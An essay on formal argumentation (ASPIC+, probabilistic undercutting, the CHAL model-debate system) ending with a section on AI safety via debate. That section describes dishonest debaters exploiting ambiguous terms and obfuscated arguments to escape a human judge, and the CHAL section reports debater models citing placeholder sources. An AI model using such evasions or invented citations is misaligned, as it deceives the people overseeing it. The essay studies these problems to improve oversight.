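The user has to say which arguments are weaker. She might rank witnesses by reliability, or laws by precedence. She might also prefer more specific information, so that what we know about penguins outranks what we know about birds in general.

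Modgil and Prakken explain why strength matters for some attacks and not others. When two arguments reach opposite conclusions, someone has to compare their strength. An undercutting argument gives a reason not to draw the inference, so making the attacked argument stronger doesn't help. For example, if a red lamp is lighting a wall, the wall's red appearance is not a good reason to conclude that it is red, however good the observer's eyesight.

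One objection is that a vague rumour of a red lamp shouldn't cancel the evidence of our eyes. Modgil and Prakken allow a third argument to attack the claim that the lamp is on, and strength does matter for that attack. But without such an argument, even a rumour defeats the inference completely. This is a weakness of a system in which an argument either succeeds or fails.

The strength conditions on undermining and rebutting don't apply to contraries, which succeed whatever their strength. For example, "a train is coming" is a contrary of the default that no train is coming.

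Yuste-Ginel considers an observer who doesn't know how someone else ranks two arguments with opposite conclusions. The first may defeat the second, the second may defeat the first, or each may defeat the other. At least one argument is defeated under any ranking, so nobody can accept both conclusions by being vague about which is stronger.

#### How strong is a chain of steps?

Ranking two arguments is harder when one of them has several steps. Modgil and Prakken compare two ranking methods using the example of a professor who snores in a university library. Snoring is misbehaviour, and the library may deny access to people who misbehave, but it may not deny access to professors. Suppose the rule about misbehaviour outranks the rule about professors, but the step from snoring to misbehaviour is the least certain of the three. Suppose also that we are less sure that he snored than that he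 is a professor.

The professor loses his access under the last-link method, which compares only the arguments' final steps, but keeps it under the weakest-link method, which compares their least certain premises and steps.

Modgil and Prakken then give an example with the same structure but a different subject. A man born in Scotland is presumably Scottish, and Scots presumably like whisky, but he is also a fitness enthusiast, and fitness enthusiasts presumably don't. Here it seems right to count the doubt about whether he is Scottish. They report that some have thought the last-link method suits legal rules and the weakest-link method suits questions of fact.

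Line 3 concerns a matter of fact, so the weakest-link method fits it better than the last-link method. The weakest-link method counts the uncertainty of line 2, for which the model cites nothing, against the whole argument, whereas the last-link method would ignore that uncertainty.

### The working-from-home argument as a graph

The manager's undermining attack uses the crowded flats against line 2 of the model's argument, her undercutting attack uses the programmers' teamwork against the step to line 3, and her rebutting attack uses last year's output against line 3 itself. The table gives the result of each attack on its own, according to the grounded extension.

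| Attack | If the attacker is stronger | If they are equally strong | If the attacker is weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undermining | Reject line 2; leave line 3 open | Leave lines 2 and 3 open | Accept lines 2 and 3 |
| Undercutting | Accept line 2; leave line 3 open | Accept line 2; leave line 3 open | Accept line 2; leave line 3 open |
| Rebutting | Accept line 2; reject line 3 | Accept line 2; leave line 3 open | Accept lines 2 and 3 |

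Line 1 still stands because none of these attacks concerns it. Undermining depends on the relative strength of line 2 and the survey because each counts against the other. If the programmers' homes are noisy, line 2 is false, but if line 2 is true, the manager has misread her survey. When the two are equally strong, the manager hasn't established that line 2 is false, but the model can no longer use line 2.

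An undercutting attack can also restore a defeated argument. Suppose the argument from last year's output is weaker than the model's argument, because the experiment lasted only three months. The model's argument then defeats it. But if the manager also shows that the model's step fails for people who work in teams, nothing is left to defeat the argument from last year. She should then accept that her programmers would be less productive at home because of last year's output, since the undercutting attack itself gave her no reason to think so.

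The model can undercut the manager's rebutting argument in turn. If the company was replacing its servers during those three months, last year's output is a poor guide to the effect of home working, and line 3 is open again. To restore its own argument, the model would still have to answer the point about teamwork.

### Joint and independent support

Lines 1 and 2 support line 3 jointly. A trial in a Chinese call centre shows little about these programmers unless they share the conditions that produced the gain, and sharing those conditions is irrelevant if there was no gain. In ASPIC+, both lines are parts of one argument, which is defeated if either part is. A further conclusion drawn from line 3, such as "the company should let them work at home", would also be defeated.

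Now suppose the model adds that programmers at home would save an hour's commute and spend some of it working. This supports line 3 independently of line 2, so it still holds if line 2 is refuted. Dstl's *dung framework*, a demonstration of Dung's method, has a similar example with two arguments that the grass is wet, one because the sprinkler is on and the other because of rain. Adding that it is cloudy, so the sprinkler is off, defeats the first argument, but the second still supports the conclusion that the grass is wet.

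A critic who faces independent arguments therefore has to answer all of them or rebut the conclusion. Rebutting is not always easier. ASPIC+ compares arguments in pairs, so the manager's rebutting argument has to be no weaker than either the Ctrip argument or the argument from commuting. But the pairwise comparison also helps her, because the two arguments gain no strength from agreeing.

Arguments that look independent may rely on the same unstated premise. Similarly, two newspapers might report a gain from home working after reading the same press release, and a critic who discredits the release undermines both reports. Both of the model's arguments depend on the programmers having somewhere to work at home. The manager's survey may therefore also damage the argument from commuting, although neither Ctrip nor quiet appears in that argument.

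Joint support also comes in degrees. Someone who knew only that home working had raised output at Ctrip would have a slight reason to expect a gain elsewhere. Without line 2, the model's argument fails, but the manager might still give the trial a little weight under a broader, less reliable warrant.

### The red wall in numbers

Probabilities can express partial success, which the graph cannot. Suppose your prior probability that a wall is red is 0.2. It will look red with probability 0.95 if it is red and with probability 0.05 if it isn't. You look, and it looks red.

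The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' theorem tells us to multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the wall is red than if it isn't. Here the ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19:

1/4 × 19 = 4.75.

Odds of 4.75 to 1 correspond to a probability of 4.75/5.75, or about 0.83.

Then you learn that a red lamp is shining on the wall. A white wall would have looked red too, so the likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 1 and your belief returns to 0.2.

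Suppose that instead of learning about a lamp, you hear a witness say that the wall is not red. She is 99 times as likely to say this if the wall isn't red as if it is. The odds that it is red become 4.75/99, a probability of about 0.05.

| What you have learned | Probability that the wall is red |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| It looks red | 0.83 |
| It looks red, and the lamp is on | 0.20 |
| It looks red, and the witness denies that it is | 0.05 |
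| The lamp is on, but you haven't looked | 0.20 |
| The witness denies that it is red, but you haven't looked | 0.003 |

You can't always tell from the final probability which kind of attack took place. A less reliable witness, whose denial had a ratio of only 19 to 1, would also bring your belief back to 0.2. A better test, suggested by the last two rows, is whether the attack would have changed your belief about the wall's colour if you had never looked at the wall. Learning about the lamp would not have changed it, but the witness's denial would have.

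Partial undercutting takes one more number. Suppose that before you looked, there was a 1% chance that the lamp was on, whatever the wall's colour. The 0.05 includes the cases in which the lamp made another colour look red. If you looked and then learned that the lamp was off, your belief would rise slightly, to 0.85. If a rumour leaves you thinking that there is one chance in ten that it is on, your belief should be

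0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.79.

So the rumour costs you four percentage points, whereas in ASPIC+ it would defeat the inference entirely.

Independent support limits how much a successful attack can remove. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, together multiply the odds by 16. Two premises that are useless apart can have the same combined ratio. If an attack removes one piece of evidence, the other still multiplies the odds by 4, but if it removes one premise, the other leaves the odds unchanged.

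| | Independent evidence | Joint premises |
|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One removed | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Both removed | 0.20 | 0.20 |

#### Kotzen's account

The philosopher Matthew Kotzen has formalised rebutting and undercutting in terms of probability. A simple version of the approach begins with evidence E that raises the probability of a hypothesis H. Further information D defeats that support if

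P(H | E and D) < P(H | E).

D is a pure undercutter if it also leaves the probability of H unchanged when we don't have E, so that P(H | D) = P(H), as the lamp does. D is a pure rebutter if D alone lowers the probability of H and E's likelihood ratio stays the same, as with the witness.

Kotzen also discusses hybrid defeat, in which one piece of information both cancels the evidence for a belief and counts against the belief. Suppose that red lamps are four times as common in rooms whose walls are not red. Learning about the lamp then does both, so your confidence that the wall is red falls below 0.2, to about 0.06.

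In another possibility, which he calls bidirectional defeat, information that would support the conclusion by itself becomes a defeater when you also have other evidence. Suppose a reliable decorator tells you that the wall is red, which raises your belief to 0.83. Her less reliable apprentice then says that it is red, but that she has never seen it and is only repeating what he told her. If his word has a ratio of 2 and you believe him about the decorator, your belief drops to 0.33, even though he agrees with her that the wall is red. If he had spoken first, he would have raised it from 0.2 to 0.33.

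### Weisberg's objection

In the calculation, you learned a definite statement, "the wall looks red", and updated on it. Some philosophers think that experience often changes our beliefs more directly than this. You glance at the wall and become 83% confident that it is red, without first forming a belief about how it looks. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, now called Jeffrey conditionalization. If experience changes the probability of R, "the wall is red", from P(R) to P′(R), then the new probability of any other statement X is

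P′(X) = P(X | R) P′(R) + P(X | not-R) P′(not-R).

The rule is rigid, meaning it does not change the probability of X given R or of X given not-R. Weisberg (2009) argues in *Commutativity or Holism?* that rigid rules cannot handle undercutting properly.

To see the problem, let X be "the lamp is on". Before you looked, X had probability 0.01 whether or not the wall was red, and by rigidity it still does. So the probability that the wall is red and the lamp is on is 0.83 × 0.01. Dividing this by 0.01, the probability that the lamp is on, gives 0.83 as the probability that the wall is red *given* that the lamp is on. Learning that the lamp is on therefore doesn't change your belief that the wall is red.

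If you had known about the lamp first, you would sensibly have ignored how the wall looked and stayed at 0.2. So the order in which you learned the two things would matter, although it shouldn't. We could make the order irrelevant by letting the wall's appearance raise your confidence even when you know about the lamp, but then the effect of an experience would not depend on your background beliefs, as it should. Weisberg concludes that neither Jeffrey's rule nor ordinary conditionalization can meet both requirements.

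Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applies Jeffrey's rule to the wrong set of possibilities. The red wall shows how a finer division could help. We can divide the possibilities by both the colour of the wall and the state of the lamp, and let the experience change all four probabilities:

| Possibility | Before you look | After the wall looks red |
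|---|---|---|
| Red wall, lamp on | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Red wall, lamp off | 0.198 | 0.817 |
| Other colour, lamp on | 0.008 | 0.035 |
| Other colour, lamp off | 0.792 | 0.139 |

If you then learn that the lamp is on, only the first and third rows remain. A red wall accounts for 0.009 of their combined 0.044, so the probability that the wall is red is about 0.2, as it should be. Before you learn this, the experience has already raised the probability that a lamp is on from 1% to about 4%.

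These numbers came from the earlier calculation, and Jeffrey's rule itself would not have supplied them. Gallow accepts Weisberg's objection for a related reason, which is that the standard rules don't specify how to respond to evidence whose meaning depends on our theories. He proposes a new rule that does. Miller defends the old rules by limiting what they are meant to do. On his view, conditionalization is only one part of how we learn from perception, and the other part can make beliefs about the wall and the lamp depend on each other. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, denies that there is any problem.

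Wagner's and Miller's replies save Jeffrey's rule, but they don't explain how an experience should change the four probabilities. The objection is much less troubling for stated arguments. The manager became more confident by reading a report, not by glancing at Ctrip, so she can update on the statement that Bloom and colleagues reported a gain. Later information about altered records will reduce that statement's effect on her confidence in the ordinary way.

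### Do people see attacks as one-way?

Undercutting is one-way in both ASPIC+ and the probabilities, so the attacked argument does not count against its attacker. In *Directionality of Attacks in Natural Language Argumentation*, Cramer and Guillaume (2018) tested whether people see conflicts between arguments this way.

The researchers gave 27 undergraduates at the University of Luxembourg 50 pairs of short arguments each and asked them to mark each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. The students were told to ignore what they knew about the subject, and to mark both arguments undecided if they attacked each other. If a student accepted one argument and rejected the other, the researchers counted the attack as one-way. In a separate study, they asked 14 experts on formal argumentation to mark the attacks within larger sets of arguments.

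In one example of undermining, the first argument is "Cody is a bird. Therefore, Cody flies", and the second is "Cody is a rabbit. Therefore, Cody is not a bird." ASPIC+ predicts a two-way conflict, because the premise that Cody is a bird counts against the second argument's conclusion. Assumption-based argumentation, in which critics can attack only assumptions, predicts a one-way attack on the first argument. In an example of undercutting, one organisation says that an encyclopedia of phonetics is full of errors, and another says that the first organisation is not a serious scientific institution.

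The table shows the percentage of answers that made each conflict one-way in the direction the researchers intended, and the percentage that made it two-way. In the first row, the one-way figures combine both directions.

| Kind of conflict | Students: one-way | Students: two-way | Experts: one-way | Experts: two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting, with neither side stronger | 14 | 65 | 0 | 86 |
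| Undermining | 16 | 69 | 42 | 52 |
| Undercutting by attacking a source | 77 | 4 | 65 | 0.4 |
| Denying a generalisation | 81 | 4 | 86 | 14 |
| Rebutting with more specific information | 65 | 20 | 60 | 24 |
| Rebutting with newer research | 56 | 38 | 36 | 57 |

Most answers fit ASPIC+. Students and experts usually treated evenly matched rebuttals as two-way and attacks on a source as one-way. The students' answers on undermining clearly fit ASPIC+, but the experts were almost evenly split. Cramer and Guillaume note that Rahwan and colleagues, whose earlier experiments included the Cody example, had assumed that such attacks were one-way, so the results of those experiments may need a new interpretation.

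The row on generalisations is harder to interpret. In one example, the first argument has the stated premise that reindeer generally have antlers, and the second is that it is "not right to say" so. By the definitions used here, the second argument undermines the first, yet both groups overwhelmingly treated the attack as one-way. Cramer and Guillaume infer that people read generalisations as rules rather than premises. That is plausible, since Toulmin would have called this one a warrant. But Cramer and Guillaume used the answers to decide which kind of attack it was, so the same answers can't also be strong evidence that people see undercutting as one-way.

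Wording may explain part of the pattern. "Not right to say" and "cannot be trusted" criticise what the other side said, while "Cody is a rabbit" just states a conflicting fact. Cramer and Guillaume's results for newer research suggest that such criticism matters. When the second argument only cited a later study, 56% of the students' answers and 36% of the experts' treated the attack as one-way. When it added that the later study "corrects mistakes" in the earlier one, the figures rose to 83% and 89%. Correcting a study's mistakes also gives a reason to distrust it, so people may have been responding to the logic, the tone or both. An attack like the red lamp, which criticises nobody, would help to separate the effects of logic and tone.

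## Cross-examining a machine-generated position

The manager has questioned the model herself so far, but she could have other models do it. In CHAL, Giovannelli and Kent's debating system, language models state and challenge positions, and a challenger must label its attack as undermining, undercutting or rebutting.

### How a CHAL debate runs

CHAL is meant for contested questions, such as whether free will exists. Each debater is a model with an assigned philosophical outlook, for instance empiricism, and a separate model acts as adjudicator. A debate runs as follows:

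1. Each debater writes down its position, split into labelled parts.
2. Each debater challenges the others. A challenge must name the part it targets, an attack type and a strategy from a fixed list.
3. The defender refutes the challenge, concedes it, or defers, which means leaving the point open.
4. The adjudicator finds for the challenger or the defender, or declares the exchange unresolved.
5. The debaters revise their positions and return to step 2 for another round.

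The working-from-home argument might look like this in CHAL's format:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Thesis | The company should let its programmers work from home |
| Claim | They would be more productive there |
| Evidence | The Ctrip trial found a 13% gain |
| Assumption | The gain came from conditions that the programmers would share |
| Definition | "More productive" means finishing more work in a week |

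Each claim also needs a written chain of reasoning that runs from the premises through a single inference to the conclusion. The debater must label the inference deductive, inductive or abductive (an inference to the best explanation). The model's original answer had only the word "so" where the inference should be. CHAL would make the model write out that step, which gives an undercutting attack a definite target. A claim must also come with a prediction that could prove false, for example that programmers who work from home for six months will finish at least 5% more than those who stay in the office.

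Debaters must list the best objections to their own positions and any questions they can't answer, and their opponents can press them on both. A debater that loses an exchange must weaken part of its position and add the winning objection to its list, and it may not yet describe that objection as fully answered. After an unresolved exchange, it adds an open question instead.

### Evidence that nobody looks up

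Assumptions and evidence both support claims in a CHAL position, but Giovannelli and Kent keep them separate because only evidence can be challenged on its source, sample and applicability. Merging them would also hide which claims rest on outside sources and which rest only on a debater's unverified commitments.

This is a good reason, but it assumes the sources are real. In one debate about free will, the Empiricist cited "Doe et al. (2024)" for brain recordings that predicted people's decisions with more than 90% accuracy. Its opponent asked how anyone knew the unpredictable remainder was only measurement noise. The Empiricist described the study's statistical methods in some detail, and the adjudicator gave this answer 0.8 out of 1 for logic. Other evidence in the debates comes from "Doe & Roe" and "Doe & Smith".

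These names look like placeholders, and no step in CHAL's procedure requires anyone to find the study. A debater can therefore invent a citation and label an assumption as evidence, which makes it look better supported. Competitive debaters must produce the original source when asked, and CHAL needs a similar rule for its challenges to evidence to be of much use.

### The list of strategies

A challenger in CHAL chooses from 27 strategies:

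| Attack type | Strategies | What the challenger can do |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | 10 | Dispute evidence or an assumption; show that a strong claim rests on weak parts; ask for a testable prediction; say that a part is rated too highly; press an admitted uncertainty; call a definition too broad or too narrow; object to the position's moral consequences or to its harm to particular people |
| Undercutting | 11 | Show that a step does not follow; expose circular reasoning, a circular or loaded definition, a shift in meaning or a confusion of two concepts; say that the conclusion overgeneralises; point out contradictions between claims or between values; object to a step from facts to norms; deny that a moral principle applies |
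| Rebutting | 6 | Offer counter-evidence or a counterexample; press an objection that the defender has not fully answered; argue that the defender's evidence better supports another conclusion; give a moral argument against the position; appeal to a stronger obligation |

Giovannelli and Kent take the three attack types from ASPIC+, but several of the strategies do not fit its definitions. Moral consequences are the clearest case. If working from home would leave some programmers lonely, that is a reason against the policy and so rebuts the thesis, but it does not suggest that any premise about productivity is false. A moral consequence would not be a relevant objection to a purely factual thesis.

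Showing that two claims contradict each other is not undercutting either, because it finds no fault with any inferential step. At least one of the claims is false, but each may still follow from its own premises. The defender must therefore give up a claim, though the challenger has not shown which one.

A critic can use some undermining strategies without claiming that anything is false. Asking for a testable prediction or pressing an admitted uncertainty is a request, and its effect depends on who has the burden of proof. A critic who objects that part of the position is rated too highly challenges the defender's confidence in that part, which may still be true.

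An objection that the evidence better supports another conclusion is a rebuttal only if the two conclusions are incompatible. Otherwise it undercuts the inference, as when an argument credits something else for a team's higher output and the objection is that output rose because the company had abolished most of its meetings.

The models also apply the labels unevenly. Giovannelli and Kent print a complete position from one debate, with the objections the debater had recorded against it. One objection, labelled "undermining", is that certain brain signals might reflect general conflict monitoring instead of a person's veto over an action. Another, labelled "undercutting", is that magnetic stimulation of the brain might change behaviour directly instead of through the feeling of free choice. Both objections offer an alternative explanation of a finding, and the strategy recorded for both is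 "present_alternative", which is not on the list.

Mislabelling an attack has little effect on what happens next. The adjudicator scores the two sides' arguments, and a defender that loses has to weaken its position whichever type of attack succeeded. The part of the position that the challenger names matters more than the label. Instead of labelling the attack, the challenger could be required to say which claims the defender may keep if the challenge succeeds. That would be harder to answer carelessly, and it would show the difference that the three labels are supposed to mark.

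### Adding up a position

Every definition, assumption, piece of evidence and claim in CHAL has a strength between 0 and 1. The debater proposes each strength, but no part can be stronger than the weakest part it depends on. A definition limits the strength of the assumptions and evidence that use it, and these limit the strength of the claims.

CHAL calculates the strength of the thesis from the claims. With n claims of strengths s₁ to sₙ, and with the system's default settings, it is

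[(s₁ + … + sₙ)/n] × [n/(n + 1)].

The first factor is the average strength of the claims. The second rises with the number of claims, from 1/2 for one claim to 3/4 for three and 9/10 for nine.

Suppose a thesis has three claims with strengths of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which all depend on one definition.

| What the challenger achieves | Claims | Average | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.525 |
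| Cuts the strongest claim to 0.5 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Cuts the shared definition to 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

Attacking the definition weakens the thesis twice as much as attacking the best claim, so a challenger trying to weaken the thesis should start with definitions.

#### More claims, more strength

The n in the formula cancels, leaving the sum of the strengths divided by n + 1. So a new claim raises the thesis's strength whenever the claim is stronger than the thesis. Suppose the debater in the example adds a fourth claim, that most programmers own a computer, and gives it a strength of 0.95. The thesis's strength rises from 0.525 to 0.61, even though the new claim is barely relevant to the thesis.

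An opponent may challenge the padding, but CHAL encourages it by showing a debater, before each revision, how much its thesis would gain from adding a claim, strengthening existing claims or dropping the weakest.

The formula also scores short arguments too low. A thesis that follows deductively from one certain claim gets 0.5, the same as a thesis with two claims at 0.75 each.

Whether extra claims should strengthen a thesis depends on how they support it. If the three original claims are independent and the thesis needs all of them, the chance that they all hold is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.34. If any one of them would be enough, the chance that at least one holds is about 0.98. CHAL gives 0.525 in both cases.

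#### Is the weakest support a fair ceiling?

The ceiling makes sense when a claim needs all its premises, because the probability that two premises are both true cannot exceed the probability of the less likely one. If anything, the ceiling is too high. Two independent premises at 0.7 are both true only 49% of the time, but the claim could still keep 0.7 under CHAL. The rule resembles the weakest-link method in ASPIC+.

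The ceiling is wrong when the supports are independent. Suppose a claim rests on a trial with a strength of 0.8, and the debater then finds a survey with a strength of 0.5 that also supports it. The survey should raise confidence in the claim or at worst leave it unchanged. CHAL instead lowers the ceiling from 0.8 to 0.5, which gives the debater a reason to leave the survey out. The debater could base a separate claim on the survey, but then two nearly identical claims would both count toward the thesis.

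It is also odd to let a definition limit the strength of evidence. If the model defines "more productive" badly, it is less clear that the Ctrip trial bears on the manager's question, but the trial is just as reliable. The limit therefore belongs on the step from the trial to the claim.

#### Unsupported and refuted claims

Giovannelli and Kent say that strengths are probabilities, so a claim at 0.9 has roughly a 10% chance of being wrong. On that reading, a claim at 0 is certainly false. But they also describe 0 as "no credible support", which is all the manager would establish by undercutting the model's only argument. CHAL uses 0 for both conditions, so a claim that has lost its support can look like a refuted one.

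CHAL is similarly loose in how it treats successful defences. Each time the adjudicator rejects a challenge, the strength of the challenged part rises by 0.02, up to 0.15 above its original value. When a claim survives, everything that supports it also gains 0.02, including parts nobody examined. But a successful defence supports a claim only if the challenger would probably have found a fault had there been one, and CHAL doesn't measure how good the challengers are.

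### One question, three judges

The adjudicator scores each side on logic and ethics, then combines the two scores using weights the user sets. A side wins the exchange if its combined score is at least 0.15 higher than the other side's. The user also chooses which system of logic and which ethical theory the adjudicator applies.

To see how much these choices matter, Giovannelli and Kent had an Empiricist and a Supernaturalist debate whether free will exists. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, played both debaters and the adjudicator. Giovannelli and Kent ran ten five-round debates under each of three settings, always from the same opening positions. The ethical theory was Kant's, in which the morality of an action depends on universal duties and respect for persons as autonomous agents. The debater with the better score across all exchanges, as challenger and as defender, won the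 debate.

| Adjudicator's standard | Debates the Empiricist won | Debates the Supernaturalist won | Challenger upheld | Defender upheld | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 8 | 2 | 58.6% | 33.5% | 7.8% |
| Logic and ethics equally | 10 | 0 | 63.7% | 24.5% | 11.8% |
| Ethics only | 2 | 9 | 13.5% | 13.3% | 73.2% |

(The wins in the last row add up to 11, presumably because one debate was a tie.)

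So the favoured side changed with the judge's values. Giovannelli and Kent think the system is working properly when this happens, since they want the adjudicator to find the most defensible position under a stated standard. That is reasonable for some questions, such as whether a company *should* let its staff work from home, where people can expect the answer to depend on values.

Whether free will exists is a question of fact, however, and the ethical adjudicator treated denying it as an offence against human dignity. In one exchange under the equal weighting, the Supernaturalist objected that brain signals which predict a decision need not cause it. The Empiricist replied that stimulating the brain changes people's decisions. The adjudicator accepted that this answered the objection but still ruled for the Supernaturalist, partly on the grounds that denying free will undermines autonomy,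 which may be a reason to want free will to exist but is not evidence that it does.

In the exchange about the brain recordings from "Doe et al.", the Empiricist led by 0.8 to 0.6 on logic and trailed by 0.3 to 0.5 on ethics. Both sides averaged 0.55, so a question about measurement noise ended in a draw.

The reversal is also weaker than it looks from the number of wins. The ethical adjudicator left nearly three-quarters of the exchanges unresolved, because most of them raised no ethical issue, and both debaters finished with an average thesis strength of 0.52. Under logic alone, the Supernaturalist's thesis had fallen from 0.53 to 0.35.

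The ethical adjudicator was also inconsistent. In two of the debates, the Empiricist made almost the same objection to the premise that moral responsibility implies free will, and the Supernaturalist gave almost the same reply. The adjudicator gave the reply 0.8 and the objection 0.3 in one debate, and reversed those scores in the other. Giovannelli and Kent attribute this to a real tension in Kantian ethics, but it could equally be noise in the model's judgment. They could have found out by giving the adjudicator the same exchange many times.

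A second experiment added a third debater, a Phenomenologist, to the equally weighted setting. The Empiricist's final thesis strength averaged 0.39 instead of 0.49. With two opponents, it faced about twice as many challenges, and every lost exchange forces a cut in strength, so the lower average does not show that its position had become worse.

None of this shows whether naming the type of attack helps. Giovannelli and Kent count the attacks of each type but do not say how often each type succeeded. In the debates judged on logic alone, the Empiricist averaged 16.3 undermining attacks, 7.8 undercutting attacks and 0.8 rebutting attacks per debate, and the Supernaturalist's figures were similar. Rebuttals were rare even though the debaters held opposite views, perhaps because each challenge has to target a part of the opponent's position. The experiments varied the adjudicator, the number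 of debaters and the topic, but testing the labels would require running the same debates without them.

Giovannelli and Kent list mostly practical limitations. CHAL has only an adversarial mode, smaller models may have trouble following its strict format, and it could include more philosophical outlooks. A debate between two models costs about $2, but the number of exchanges grows with the square of the number of debaters. They do not list the fact that sources go unchecked, or that the adjudicator's verdicts have not been compared with those of human experts.

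### Looking for inconsistent answers

An older design does not use attack types. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), one language model, the examiner, questioned another about a factual claim the other had made. The examiner asks some opening questions, then follow-up questions based on the answers, for at most five turns. It then judges the claim correct or incorrect. One model can play both parts under different instructions.

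In one example, a model claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, the model answers Hymenaeus and describes Hera as the goddess of marriage and the wife of Zeus. The examiner concludes that the original claim was wrong.

The examiner has no outside sources to consult, so it can judge the claim only by how consistent the answers are with one another. Cohen and colleagues tested this method with ChatGPT and other models of the time. They found that it caught more than 70% of the false claims, and that more than 80% of the claims the examiner rejected were false.

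As with a witness's prior inconsistent statement, the examiner still has to guess which of the conflicting answers is false. If several later answers agree with one another but not with the original claim, it is reasonable to guess that the original claim is false. But a model that has learned a common mistake will probably repeat it however the question is worded, so the examiner will find no conflict.

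The manager could use this method to look for an invented source by asking the model, in several separate conversations, how many employees took part in the Ctrip trial and how long it lasted. If the trial was invented, the numbers might well differ each time, which would make her suspicious before she had searched for the paper. She would learn much less about line 2, because the answers could all agree that her programmers have quiet homes even if the model has no information about those homes.

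### Attacking only grounds and warrants

*SMADE-IE* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) limits which parts of an argument a critic may attack. The system finds and labels names and relationships in a text. It uses a separate model for each kind of label, so one model may label "Amazon" a person while another labels it an organisation.

When that happens, each model must give an argument for its label, based on Toulmin's layout. The ground is the evidence in the sentence, and the warrant explains how that evidence supports the label. The argument also includes backing and a possible objection. A separate scoring program rates how well the text supports each argument, and only the two best go on to a debate, where each side may attack only the other's ground and warrant. Huang and colleagues chose these two elements because they support the claim directly, while the others add context or secondary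 support.

The scoring program also decides how much an attack counts. If φ is its rating of a piece of text, the strength of an attack is

σ(γ[φ(attack) − φ(target)]),

where γ controls how sharply the result responds to the difference in ratings and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the attack and its target have equal ratings, the result is 0.5, so even an attack that is no better supported than its target does some damage. The system keeps running totals for and against each label and stops when they settle or when one label is clearly ahead. A debater may reword a ground or warrant that has lost most of its credibility, but each rewording counts for less than the one before, so it can't keep rescuing a bad argument by paraphrase.

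The restriction suits this task because the labels exclude one another. Evidence that Amazon is an organisation is already evidence that it isn't a person, so a separate rebutting attack is unnecessary. The restriction would do harm in the manager's case, because she could say that Ctrip's conditions differ from her own but not that her teams finished less when they worked from home last year.

In SMADE-IE, an attack counts for less if the attacker's own ground and warrant have lost credibility. This rule, too, would be a mistake outside a contest of this kind, because a critic who undercuts an argument does not need a case of her own. Simon's criticism of the ornithologist Herbert would have been just as good if Simon had held a bad theory about swans.

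When Huang and colleagues removed the debate from the system, accuracy fell by about one to five percentage points on all four tasks they tried. Since they removed the whole debate, the drop does not show whether the restriction to grounds and warrants helped. They warn that the scoring program's errors can carry through to the final decision.

### Debate as a way to supervise AI

AI safety researchers are interested in debate because people may soon have to supervise models that know far more than they do. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge who may be unable to answer it alone. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, so that the honest debater would usually win.

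#### Why Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested forms of debate with human debaters and described the results in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020). Dishonest debaters often avoided refutation by using a term that could mean two things, waiting for the honest debater to attack one meaning, and then saying they had meant the other. The judge could not easily tell whether this was a clarification or a trick.

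The model in the working-from-home argument could do the same with "conditions". If the manager says her programmers' homes are noisy, it can reply that "conditions" meant equipment. If she then says their equipment is poor, it can reply that the word meant freedom from interruptions by colleagues.

Barnes and Christiano's remedy was to let a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy hasn't seen the later objection, so it can't adapt its answer to fit. The manager would ask a copy of the model from just after it wrote line 2 what "conditions" meant. If the answer was "quiet", the later talk of equipment would look like an evasion.

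Courts keep witnesses from hearing one another's testimony for a similar reason, but they can't question a witness as she was an hour ago. Anyone with access to a language model can easily question it as it was earlier in a conversation by running it again on only the first part.

#### Obfuscated arguments

Cross-examination works against a debater who knows where the weak point is and is hiding it. Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* described a harder case, in which neither debater knows where the weak point is. The dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion, and the honest debater is confident that it contains a mistake but can't find it.

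Suppose N is the product of two different, very large primes, and a dishonest debater argues that N is prime. The debater divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into 1,000 ranges and claims, as a separate premise for each range, that N has no factor there. If all 1,000 premises were true, N would be prime, but only 999 of them are true.

Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors, so the honest debater can know that the conclusion is false. She can then infer that one of the premises is false, but she can't tell which, because each range is far too large to search. If the judge asks her to name the faulty premise, she can only guess, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. Questioning a copy of her opponent does not help, because the copy can't locate the factor either.

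In this example she could still win with a rebutting attack, by showing the judge the test. The problem is serious when the judge cannot follow her grounds for rejecting the conclusion. The judge then sees a long argument in which the critic can't point to a single error, and a long sound argument would look the same.

#### The prover and the estimator

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2025) proposes an answer that gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover breaks its claim into smaller statements. The estimator only has to say how probable each statement is, not find the false one. The prover then picks one statement and says whether its estimated probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that statement.

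In the large-number example, the estimator can give each premise a 99.9% chance of being true, which is the right estimate for someone who doesn't know where the factor is. To show that any one estimate is wrong, the prover would need information about that premise's range that the estimator lacks, and it has none. So the prover no longer gains from a mistake that it can't find itself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win this game without much more computing power than its opponent, but their proof assumes stability, which roughly means that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. The argument about N fails this condition badly. Raising the estimate for each premise from 99.9% to 100% changes the conclusion from N being certainly not prime to N being certainly prime.

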